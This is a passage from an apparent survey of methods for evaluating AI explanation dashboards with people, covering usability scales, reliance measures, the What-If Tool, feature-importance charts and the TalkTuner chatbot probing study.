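| Prediction of the model's output | Guesses about what the model will do with new inputs | Whether people's idea of the model holds for new cases | Whether they would make the same effort at work |
| Task performance | Correct decisions with and without the display | Whether the display improves results | Whether people notice the model's errors |
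| Appropriate reliance | Decisions when the model is right and when it is wrong, counted separately | Whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice | Whether the benefit lasts or extends to other tasks |

Chromik sorts studies of explanations into tests of satisfaction, comprehension and performance, which roughly match the top, middle and bottom of the table. Evidence generally gets stronger further down the table, but a careful comprehension test is better evidence than a badly designed decision task.

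### Adoption, satisfaction and the SUS

Adoption figures are useful because they come from real work. The 1,000 people at Google who used LLM Comparator presumably benefited from it, but they may have had no better tool. Satisfaction is easier to measure than adoption but harder to interpret, because people can like a display without changing anything they do.

The usual measure of usability is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke published in 1996. People rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are positive and the even-numbered ones negative. The first statement in HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) is "I think that I would like to use this system frequently."

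To score the SUS, researchers subtract 1 from each odd-numbered rating and subtract each even-numbered rating from 5. Every statement then contributes between 0 and 4 points, with more points for a better experience. They add up the points and multiply by 2.5. One person's ratings might look like this:

| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
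| Rating | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Points | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The points add up to 25, so the score is 62.5, which is not a percentage. The benchmark of 68 is roughly the midpoint of products' average scores, and a product averaging 62.5 would score lower than about two-thirds of products.

The first statement in the System Usability Scale, which asks whether people would like to use the system frequently, doesn't suit a dashboard that they open for one investigation and then close. Researchers can leave it out and multiply the remaining points by 100/36 instead of 2.5, which keeps the score on a scale of 0 to 100. In a collection of 9,156 completed questionnaires, dropping any one statement changed the average score by less than a point.

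None of the ten statements is about whether the content is correct, so a dashboard with a wrong label on every feature could still get a high score.

### Self-rated understanding

People often overrate how well they understand a model. Chromik reports two studies, with 40 supervised participants and 107 crowd workers, in which people explored explanations of a model's predictions, then described the model in their own words and predicted its output. In both studies, people's average rating of their own understanding had fallen by the end. The crowd workers spent less time and understood less than the supervised group, but rated their understanding higher.

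Ratings can also miss real learning. In *Better Together?* (2024), most novices rated their understanding the same before and after they saw explanations of an AI system, yet they said in conversation that it had improved. The explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they had raised their standard for "good understanding". Questionnaire ratings may therefore not reflect what users learn from a dashboard that reveals a model's complexity.

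### What a questionnaire revealed about a risk dashboard

Self-ratings are still useful for finding what confuses users. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dashboard that grades 18 AI models from F− to A+ on four risks from an EU code of practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. The grades summarize the models' results on 19 benchmarks (standard tests), and a higher score means a safer model.

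Users can choose between two summaries of a model's results. One averages the results over several versions of each test question, while the other counts only the worst result for each question. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B both score 72 on average, but in the worst case Llama scores 36 and Gemma scores 50.

A slider also lets users decide how much a model's general capability should count against it:

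score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c the capability score and w the slider's position, from 0 to 1. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80 when w is 0, 57 when w is 0.5 and 40 when w is 1. Someone who didn't know this could easily mistake a capable model for a badly behaved one.

Emmerson and colleagues recruited 21 volunteers who were easy to reach. They collected no identifying information, so it is unclear how many of the volunteers were non-experts. The volunteers explored the dashboard freely and then rated 13 statements from 1 to 5. The table shows how many volunteers gave a 4 or 5 to each of seven statements.

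| Statement, shortened | Ratings of 4 or 5, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| It is clear whether a higher score is better | 20 |
| I can tell whether I am seeing the worst case or the average | 17 |
| I understand how that choice can change the interpretation of a ranking | 14 |
| I can tell missing measurements from poor performance | 12 |
| It is clear that one score can't show that an organization is "safe" | 12 |
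| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

At least ten people, then, felt they understood the score but were not confident about its limits. Of the 13 statements, the three about limits got the fewest high ratings. This gives the designers a specific problem to fix, for example by stating next to each grade what it doesn't cover.

Emmerson and colleagues point out that they measured only perceived understanding. People tend to overrate their understanding, so the high ratings are weaker evidence than the low ones. A comprehension test could have included a question such as "Does an A for cyberattacks mean that the model cannot help with one?"

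### Comprehension tests and three levels of evaluation

On a comprehension test with four options per question, people who know nothing will get about a quarter of the answers right by guessing. The test is also unfair if its questions use terms from only one of the two displays being compared, because this favors the people who saw that display.

Predicting a model's output is more demanding than answering questions about the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this task forward simulation. People see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In a variant called counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change to change the output. The experiments in which people predicted which image would activate a unit were a form of forward simulation.

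Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded:** the intended users carry out the real task or part of it, such as doctors making diagnoses. The baseline should include explanations written by people.
- **Human-grounded:** people, often without special training, do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Forward simulation belongs here.
- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and researchers calculate a substitute for the quality of an explanation, such as how few parts it has.

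The third level is suitable when a method is still immature, or when experiments with people have already validated the substitute. Neuronpedia's automated scores for feature labels are at this level. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not settle which simple tasks and substitutes predict results in real use.

### When an easier task gives a different answer

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested one such link in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020). A proxy task is an artificial task that stands in for the real one. Participants saw 24 pictures of meals and had help from a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognized.

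In the proxy task, 183 US crowd workers saw the correct fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 others judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's advice with explanations, 19 saw the advice alone and 18 had no help. Everyone who got explanations saw both kinds, in a random order.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
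| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Real task** | | |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed between the tasks, so a designer relying on the proxy task would have misjudged which explanation users would like. In the real task, people preferred and trusted the ingredient list, although it made them worse at catching the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the list took more effort to check, and that people who were free to skip checking accepted the advice.

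Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations, so measuring only overall accuracy would not have revealed this. Accuracy was 46% without help, 68% with advice alone and 74% with explanations. Even with explanations, participants did no better than the AI would have done alone.

The AI was simulated, so the results don't depend on how good models were in 2020. But they come from one subject area and sessions of about ten minutes, and people may treat AI advice differently now. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

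Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the real task while thinking aloud, or saying what was on their minds as they worked. Eight of the 11 preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. The researchers think that having to talk made people examine the explanations more closely. These participants also differed from the crowd workers in other ways, so the method may not fully explain the result. Still, the result suggests that think-aloud studies, though good at revealing why people get stuck, may make them more careful than usual.

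### Measuring reliance

Suppose a model is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases and its users follow it every time. They would get 70 cases right, and a questionnaire would probably show that they trust the model, but they would catch none of its 30 errors.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance requires people to tell right advice from wrong, which someone who follows all advice isn't doing.

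To measure this, researchers usually have people answer on their own, then show them the advice and let them revise. Suppose a user's first answers are right in 60 of the 100 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right at first | 45 | 15 |
| User wrong at first | 25 | 15 |

The user and the model disagree in 25 + 15 = 40 cases. Only these cases show whether the user relies on the model, because in the other 60 the user may have ignored its advice and reached the same answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore uses two measures that cover only disagreements. Relative AI reliance is how often the user switched to the model's answer when the model was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the user kept their first answer when the model was wrong.

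| | Always follows | Never follows | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the model | 100 | 60 | 85 |
| Correct final answers | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| Relative AI reliance | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

A study that measured only agreement with the model would rank the first user highest. That user scores ten points more than they would alone, so always following the model is reasonable for someone who can't recognize its errors. But it is also risky, because the user's score depends entirely on the model. If an update reduced the model to 50 right answers, the user would score 50 and have no way of noticing.

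For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes weight of advice, which measures how far people move their estimates toward the model's answer. If someone first values a house at $200,000, sees a prediction of $300,000 and settles on $250,000, they have moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. As with agreement, a high weight is good only if the model's advice is good.

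Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through users' behavior, nearly all with novices. They report that aids such as explanations had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. The studies used different measures, so their results are hard to compare, but the results are no reason to assume that adding an explanation improves reliance.

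### Study designs and uncertainty

Each of these measures is more informative when researchers compare the dashboard with another display. In a within-subjects study, every participant uses both displays, so differences in ability between people largely cancel out. However, participants may do better with the second display because of practice. Researchers can balance this effect by having half the participants start with each display. The interactive model card study did not do this.

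In a between-subjects study, each person uses only one display, ideally assigned at random. Experience with one display therefore can't affect how people do with the other, but the study needs more participants than if everyone used both. A field deployment puts the tool into people's ordinary work, often for weeks. This is the most realistic setting, but it can't show what people would have achieved without the tool unless there is a comparison group.

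Suppose 25 people use a new dashboard and 25 others use plain text. On a 20-question test, the dashboard group averages 14 right answers and the text group averages 12, and scores within each group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4. The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, or 2/4 = 0.5, which researchers usually call medium. Effect sizes let researchers compare studies that use different tests.

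The standard error of the difference is

4 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 1.13

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 4.3 questions, so the dashboard might add four right answers or none. The smallest detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study of this size would find statistically significant four times out of five. Here it is about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.2 questions, so the study was too small to reliably detect a benefit of two questions. Detecting a benefit that small would take about 63 people per group.

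A within-subjects design could detect a smaller effect with fewer people. If the same 25 people used both displays and their scores on the two had a correlation of 0.7, the smallest detectable effect would fall to about 1.7 questions.

A result that isn't statistically significant does not show that two displays are equally good. For example, Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with another teaching tool in a study of 61 people. They found a difference of 1.2 questions out of 13, but a study of that size could reliably detect only differences of 2.2 questions or more.

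### How many papers test their claims with people?

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 16 were off topic and 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested their methods with people.

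The true share is probably much higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", a very common phrase, and nobody read the other 18,001 papers. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. But they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated their method with users. Under both figures, most papers don't test their claims with people, though the estimates of how many do vary widely.

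The count is more reliable for the papers that the researchers read. All 237 on-topic papers mentioned some kind of human testing or feedback, but 109 (46%) had not evaluated their method with people. Some argued that their method was explainable by design, and others had only compared its output with human-written labels.

Many of the 128 evaluations were also weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many used college students to test tools meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists. In many papers, researchers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative.

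## Do what-if controls and feature-importance charts improve understanding?

Researchers have tested what-if controls and feature-importance charts on non-experts more thoroughly than most other displays. What-if controls let users edit an input and rerun the model, while importance charts show feature attributions as bars. Both are mainly for models of tabular data.

### The What-If Tool, step by step

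Google's What-If Tool uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works with many kinds of model. It opens on an editor for single cases and has other tabs for performance and data summaries, according to its official tour.

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this invented formula, where income and debt are in thousands of dollars:

score = 0.24 + 0.006 × income − 0.01 × debt + 0.02 × years in job

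The bank approves applications that score at least 0.50. One applicant earns $40,000, owes $12,000 and has been in the job for two years. The score is 0.24 + 0.24 − 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.40, so the bank refuses the application. With a real model, the user would usually see only the score.

The user first edits the case and reruns the model. Raising the income to $50,000 gives a score of 0.46, and the bank still refuses. If the user also cuts the debt to $8,000, the score reaches 0.50 and the bank approves.

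The second step is to find a counterfactual example, which is the most similar person in the data who got a different prediction. Other methods construct an artificial case instead. To measure similarity, the tool divides the difference in each numeric column by that column's standard deviation, so that a column in dollars doesn't outweigh one in years. For a column of categories, such as renting or owning, the distance is zero if the values match. Otherwise, it is the probability that any two people in the data share a value in that column. The tool then either adds up the distances or takes the square root of the sum of their squares.

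Suppose the standard deviations are $20,000 for income, $8,000 for debt and 5 years for time in the job, and the bank approved two similar people:

| | Refused applicant | Approved person A | Approved person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $58,000 | $46,000 |
| Debt | $12,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Years in job | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Score | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Distance, simple sum | | 0.90 | 1.08 |
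| Distance, root of squares | | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The simple sum picks person A, who differs a lot in one column, while the other rule picks person B, who differs a little in three. Wexler and colleagues made the sum the default because they thought it was more intuitive for non-experts. Neither rule accounts for how hard a change would be in real life, and a person may not be able to get an $18,000 raise. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which includes a two-day study of credit applications with 41 participants, argues that such distances can overlook how much effort people think different changes would take.

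In the third step, the tool varies one input while holding the others fixed, and plots the score. By default, it uses ten evenly spaced values between the input's lowest and highest values in the data. For the refused applicant, the plot for income is a straight line that crosses 0.50 at about $57,000.

Curves for real models can change direction. Wexler and colleagues examined a neural network that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000. It gave a score of 0.336 to someone with $3,411 in capital gains, and editing the gains to $20,000 raised the score to 0.991. But the nearest person with a high-income prediction had no capital gains at all. The curve showed why, because the network gave lower scores for small gains than for either large gains or none. A user who tried only one edit or looked only at the counterfactual would have misjudged the pattern. Even the curve can miss a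 narrow dip between two of the ten values, so users can set the range by hand.

The fourth step compares groups at different decision thresholds. Suppose each of two groups has 100 applicants, and the data record who repaid:

| | Approved | Approved among those who repaid | Approved among those who defaulted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, threshold 0.50 | 50 | 45 of 60 | 5 of 40 | 80% |
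| Group 2, threshold 0.50 | 20 | 18 of 40 | 2 of 60 | 76% |
| Group 2, threshold 0.42 | 36 | 30 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 84% |
| Group 2, threshold 0.36 | 50 | 36 of 40 | 14 of 60 | 82% |

At a threshold of 0.50 for everyone, 75% of the people in group 1 who repaid get a loan, compared with 45% in group 2. Lowering group 2's threshold to 0.42 makes these shares equal, a goal usually called equal opportunity. Lowering it to 0.36 makes the overall approval rates equal, which is called demographic parity. No threshold for group 2 achieves both while group 1's stays at 0.50. The tool can find the thresholds for a chosen goal, but users have to decide which goal is fair.

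In an early version, moving a threshold immediately rearranged all the dots on the screen. Users found the constant movement confusing, even though linked views are normally good design, so the developers replaced the dots with tables of errors and a simpler chart.

### What the published case studies tested

The developers first intended the tool for journalists, activists and civil society groups. They narrowed the audience to people with some machine-learning experience because users need a trained model and a dataset before they can start. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) also notes that integrating the tool requires programming skills.

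Wexler and colleagues report three case studies. In the first, a machine-learning researcher noticed that the curve for one input was flat for every case. A bug had kept that input from reaching the model. In the second, a software engineer compared two models of a health measurement and found that the code behind one of them had swapped the first and last readings. Both bugs had gone unnoticed, which is good evidence that the tool helps specialists.

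In the third, MIT students trained a model to imitate Boston police officers' decisions about whom to search or frisk. For many encounters, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer's ID and the date and time. The students concluded that the officer mattered more to the prediction than age, gender or race, which they hadn't expected. This finding is about their model and doesn't prove that another officer would have acted differently in the same encounter, because officers may face situations that differ in ways the data don't record.

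None of the case studies had a comparison group or a comprehension test. They show that people can discover things with what-if controls but not how often people reach false conclusions with them.

### How to read an importance chart

An importance chart for a single prediction starts from a baseline, often the average prediction, and divides the gap between the baseline and the prediction among the inputs. In the loan example, suppose the average applicant earns $55,000, owes $10,000 and has six years in the job, which gives a score of 0.59. For a simple formula like this one, an input's contribution is its weight times its difference from the average:

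| Input | Refused applicant | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $55,000 | −0.09 |
| Years in job | 2 | 6 | −0.08 |
| Debt | $12,000 | $10,000 | −0.02 |

The contributions add up to −0.19, the change from 0.59 to 0.40. The chart shows each contribution as a bar, usually with different colors for positive and negative ones. In more complicated models, the effect of one input depends on the others. SHAP, a widely used tool, divides the credit among the inputs using Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing a payoff among players.

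A bar shows how the applicant's current value compares with the baseline, not what would happen if the value changed. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants used contributions to decide whether to raise or lower an input. One reasoned that three inputs had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and should go up. The applicant's debt also has a negative bar, but raising the debt to $20,000 would lower the score to 0.32.

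### Why a contribution is not a cause

A more serious mistake is to treat a feature's contribution to the score as a cause in the world. If the applicant stays in the same job for five more years and nothing else changes, the score rises to 0.50 and the bank approves the loan. But the applicant may not have become more likely to repay. Time in a job might help people repay, or people who were already reliable might just tend to stay in their jobs longer.

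A bar in a feature-importance chart can be misleading, as an example in *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows. A model predicts diabetes from two measurements. Diabetes raises the first, but so does an unrelated factor, which the second measures. These could be, for instance, blood sugar and whether the person has just eaten. High blood sugar is less alarming after a meal, so the model has good reason to lower its estimate for people who have just eaten. The chart therefore gives the meal a negative contribution, even though eating doesn't protect against diabetes.

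*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's documentation, warns against using feature-importance charts to decide what to change to get a different outcome. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) found causal interpretations of this kind in published research and argues that they need a separate causal model, meaning explicit assumptions about what influences what. What-if controls have the same limitation because they show how a change would affect the model's prediction, not how it would affect the person.

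### Interactive controls and a comprehension test

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested both kinds of display on 199 US crowd workers, about 70% of whom said they had little or no knowledge of algorithms. The model sorted applicants to a master's program into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five displays. The control group saw only a list of the 15 inputs. The other groups saw applicants' profiles with the model's decisions. Two of these groups could edit the profiles, while the other two could only browse them. One editing group and one browsing group also saw a bar chart of how the inputs added up to the decision.

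The test had 12 questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. Some questions hid an input's name so that people couldn't answer from their general beliefs about admissions.

| Display | Correct answers, out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of inputs only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles and chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Editable profiles | 6.9 | 10.0 |
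| Editable profiles and chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Every display except the fixed profiles without a chart did significantly better than the list. The paper's text reports a significant gain for all four displays, but its statistics don't support this. The benefit did not depend on education or technical skill, which is encouraging for public dashboards.

Cheng and colleagues report that editing added 2.1 questions and the chart added 1.1. They appear to have counted the control group among the displays without editing or a chart, which makes both benefits look larger. According to the group averages, editing added 1.8 questions without the chart and 1.5 with it, while the chart added 0.8 without editing and 0.6 with it. Editing still helped clearly more than the chart, but the evidence for the chart is weaker than the reported 1.1 suggests.

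People who could edit also spent four minutes longer than those who could not, so the extra time may explain some of their advantage. They apparently had the display in front of them during the test, in which case they could have found some answers by entering the profile in question. Being able to look up answers this way is useful, but it doesn't show that they could predict the model's output without help.

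Participants rated their own understanding higher when they could edit the inputs, but not when they saw the feature-importance chart. None of the displays changed their trust. Some participants objected to having any algorithm decide on admissions, and a clearer explanation would not address that objection.

### Ranges instead of single examples

More recent evidence is less favorable to importance scores and single counterfactuals. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with a model's help. One group saw only the model's prediction. The other groups also saw importance scores, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual with a range of values for each input.

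Only the group shown ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group shown no explanation. Röber and colleagues call ranges superior to the other explanations, but the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant. The result is a reason to try ranges, but it doesn't prove that they work better than single examples.

Participants then had to predict the model's output for new houses without seeing it. None of the explanations made a significant difference to these predictions, so participants' price estimates had improved without better knowledge of the model. In a final task, people who had seen ranges left the decision to the model more often, but only when they could see all the information about a house.

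### Probing between the points of a map

What-if controls are harder to design for pictures, because changing one pixel is rarely meaningful. *From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026) describes LAPEX, a tool that places pictures on a two-dimensional map with similar ones close together. Ordinary maps let users inspect only the pictures in the dataset, but LAPEX also lets them pick an empty spot. A second network then generates a picture for that spot, and the tool sends it to the model under study. With a slider, users can gradually turn a shirt into a pair of trousers and see where the model's prediction changes.

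Sixteen computer scientists tried both LAPEX and an ordinary map. When asked how to change a picture so that the model would classify it differently, they scored an average of 90% with LAPEX and 63% with the ordinary map. The difference was significant, but with so few people, the true gain could be anywhere from 4 to 52 points. LAPEX did not significantly help them locate the boundary between two classes, and the ordinary map's clearer clusters made some of them more confident on that task.

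Generated pictures also misled people. Participants ranked three regions of the map by how much they trusted the model there. One region contained no real data, but LAPEX filled it with generated pictures that the model classified confidently. Nine of the 16 participants moved this region up in their ranking when they used LAPEX. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend marking generated pictures clearly and showing how far they are from real data. They don't recommend the tool in its current form for nontechnical users.

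A loan dashboard also needs to warn users about impossible combinations of inputs. For example, users can enter a 20-year-old with 30 years in the job, and the model will return a score that looks as reliable as any other.

### When data scientists trust the charts too much

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied whether specialists use importance charts well. They built six common problems into a test of a model that predicts income from census data, and gave 11 data scientists either SHAP or a tool for a simpler type of model whose parts can be plotted directly. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

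For example, the researchers replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age, as careless handling of missing data might. This produced a sharp spike in the chart at 38. Seven of the 11 participants did not question it. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided it made sense.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with scrambled labels, which made the least important inputs appear the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Roughly two-thirds of all participants leaned toward using the model. Only 5.6% could accurately explain the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for the other charts.

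More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, so training seems to help. The participants were specialists, but there is no reason to expect non-experts to be more critical of a polished chart. Kaur et al. (2024) later cited several studies in which both practitioners and lay users trusted such tools too much.

### Does understanding a model lower trust in it?

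*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) found that people who understood a model better tended to trust it less. About three-quarters of the 818 participants described themselves as beginners in machine learning or said they had no knowledge of it. Participants saw seven loan decisions with explanations and answered questions about the decisions, the model's fairness and their trust in it. The model was biased, approving loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set.

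In the first part of the study, 438 participants each saw one of six charts from five tools. People who saw one of the four charts that stated each input's contribution averaged 39 on the comprehension score. Those who saw one of the other two, a list of if-then rules or curves like those in the What-If Tool, averaged 23. The curves produced the highest trust. The comprehension comparison was somewhat unfair to the curves because the questions were about which input mattered most, which the curves are not meant to show.

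Comprehension and trust had a fairly weak negative correlation (−0.28). In a statistical analysis, perceived bias accounted for nearly all of it. People with higher comprehension scores saw more bias, and people who saw more bias trusted the model less. Among people who perceived the same amount of bias, comprehension made no significant difference to trust.

Three experiments then tested cause and effect:

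- Adding each input's contribution to the curves improved comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations. Perceived bias rose by 0.22 and trust fell by 0.26.
- Replacing the model with a fairer one, while keeping the same kind of chart, raised trust by 0.44.
- Keeping the biased model but using a more complicated chart raised trust by 0.20. People saw less bias, although their comprehension hardly changed.

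In the first experiment, people were right to trust the model less, because it discriminated against women. In the second, they rightly trusted the fairer model more, which rules out the simpler explanation that a clear chart makes people suspicious of any model. The third is a warning to designers that a dashboard can gain trust by making a flaw harder to notice.

Cheng and colleagues found that trust did not change, which is compatible with this. Their participants learned how an admissions model weighed its inputs, but the researchers hadn't built in a flaw for them to discover. Understanding should lower trust only if it reveals a reason for distrust. Researchers therefore need both sound and flawed models to test for appropriate reliance. Kaufman and colleagues had both, but they measured trust rather than reliance.

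Trust also depended on factors that chart design can't change. Participants trusted the model more, by 1.26 standard deviations, if they expected it to give them a loan or thought it would be right to refuse them one. This difference was larger than the effect of any design change in the study. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age.

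## What happens when chatbot users see readings of the model's internal state?

What-if controls work on inputs that users can see, but a chatbot's reply can also depend on something nobody entered, such as the model's guess about who is asking. In 2023, the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. As Weaver recounts, ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man, then switched to feminine forms once she suggested a dress. Portuguese grammar revealed the guess, which could easily have gone unnoticed in English.

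Viégas and colleagues at Harvard built TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel that shows the model's inferences about the user. Neural Transparency, a later prototype from the MIT Media Lab, shows predictions of the chatbot's personality. Both take their readings from the model's activations, and researchers tested both with people who were chatting rather than studying the model.

### How TalkTuner reads a guess about the user

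Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, worked with the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Meta's open model. To build probes for age, gender, education and social class, they needed conversations with users whose attributes were known. They found no suitable collection, so they generated 13,900 conversations with language models playing the users. To check the assigned labels, they had GPT-4 infer the attributes from the text. It matched the labels in 88% of the conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for social class, but couldn't infer education reliably enough to check those labels. The researchers dropped a nonbinary category because the probes confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

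To read a guess during a chat, the software takes three steps:

1. After the user's latest message, it adds the start of a sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is".
2. It takes the activation x at the last token, a list of 5,120 numbers.
3. A probe for one category, such as "older adult", multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then converts the total z into a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

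A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. On generated conversations held out from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute. The gender probe was less accurate on real text, averaging 85% across men and women on comments by 3,044 Reddit users with known gender.

When the researchers asked the chatbot directly for the user's gender, it declined in 88% of conversations, although the probes could find that information in its activations.

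### How TalkTuner steers the guess

To test whether the guesses affect the replies, Chen and colleagues also changed the activations. For this they trained separate control probes on the activation at the end of the user's message, without the added sentence. The software steers by moving the activation a fixed distance N in the direction v of the control probe's weights:

x + N × v

Here v has length 1 and N is 8. The software makes this change in ten layers for every token of the reply.

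Chen and colleagues tested the method on 30 questions per attribute. They generated two answers to each question under opposite settings, such as high and low social class, and asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the settings. GPT-4 did so correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers steered along the reading probes' weights instead, it was correct for only 80% to 93%, although those probes read the attributes more accurately. They suspect that moving along the best reading direction takes activations outside their normal range.

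Some effects changed the content of answers as well as their tone. Asked how to get from Los Angeles to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's class to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

The four attributes appear to the left of the chat, each with its top guess and a percentage. They start as "unknown". Users can open an attribute to see the other categories, or click an arrow to pin a guess at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer. The percentage is a probe's output and isn't necessarily the chance that the guess is right.

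### What 19 people made of TalkTuner

The study had 19 participants, 11 women and 8 men. All had used chatbots and had degrees, including nine with doctorates, and most came from science or technology, so they were not typical of the general public. They asked the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each participant used a plain chat for one task, a chat with the readings for another, and a chat with both the readings and controls for the third.

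After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education matched participants' own reports 78% of the time on average. The researchers had not asked about social class, so they couldn't check that reading.

The 78% looks less impressive next to a simple baseline. All 19 participants had been to college, and all appear to have been adults under 65. A panel that always showed "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right for everyone on the first two and for 11 of 19 on the third, an average of 86%. Such a panel would fail with a 12-year-old, but this group was too uniform to show how well the probes detect age or education.

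Over all turns, the gender readings were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Chen and colleagues found that the probes misread three of the six women with more than four turns as men. One had asked for camping ideas, one had mentioned enjoying outdoor activities, and one had said that she didn't own any dresses. The researchers warn that the sample is small and the accuracy gap may not be statistically significant. Still, the errors look like stereotypes, and Weaver reports that participants in a 2025 Harvard workshop on AI interpretability had the same worry about some probes. The stereotypes could come from the chatbot or from the probes' training conversations, in which language models played the women. One proposal from the workshop was to use real conversations instead.

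The panel can correctly show what the model assumes about a user even when that assumption is wrong. One man had given no information about his gender, but the panel showed him as female and the chatbot was suggesting dresses. For him, the reading explained the bad advice. Accuracy about users is therefore a poor measure of whether the panel shows what the model is doing. The steering experiment is better evidence.

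### Bias, discomfort and trust

Nearly half of the participants found biased answers, many by using the controls. One had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the plan shrank to eight days when he set his class to low. Three participants got more detailed answers with the gender set to male. One woman was sad to find that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile".

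These are mostly single comparisons, so chance may explain some of them. Pinning a guess at 100% may also affect the model more than an ordinary conversation would. The 30-question tests confirm that the guesses affect the answers. Someone would have to repeat the request many times under each setting to confirm that poorer users get shorter trips.

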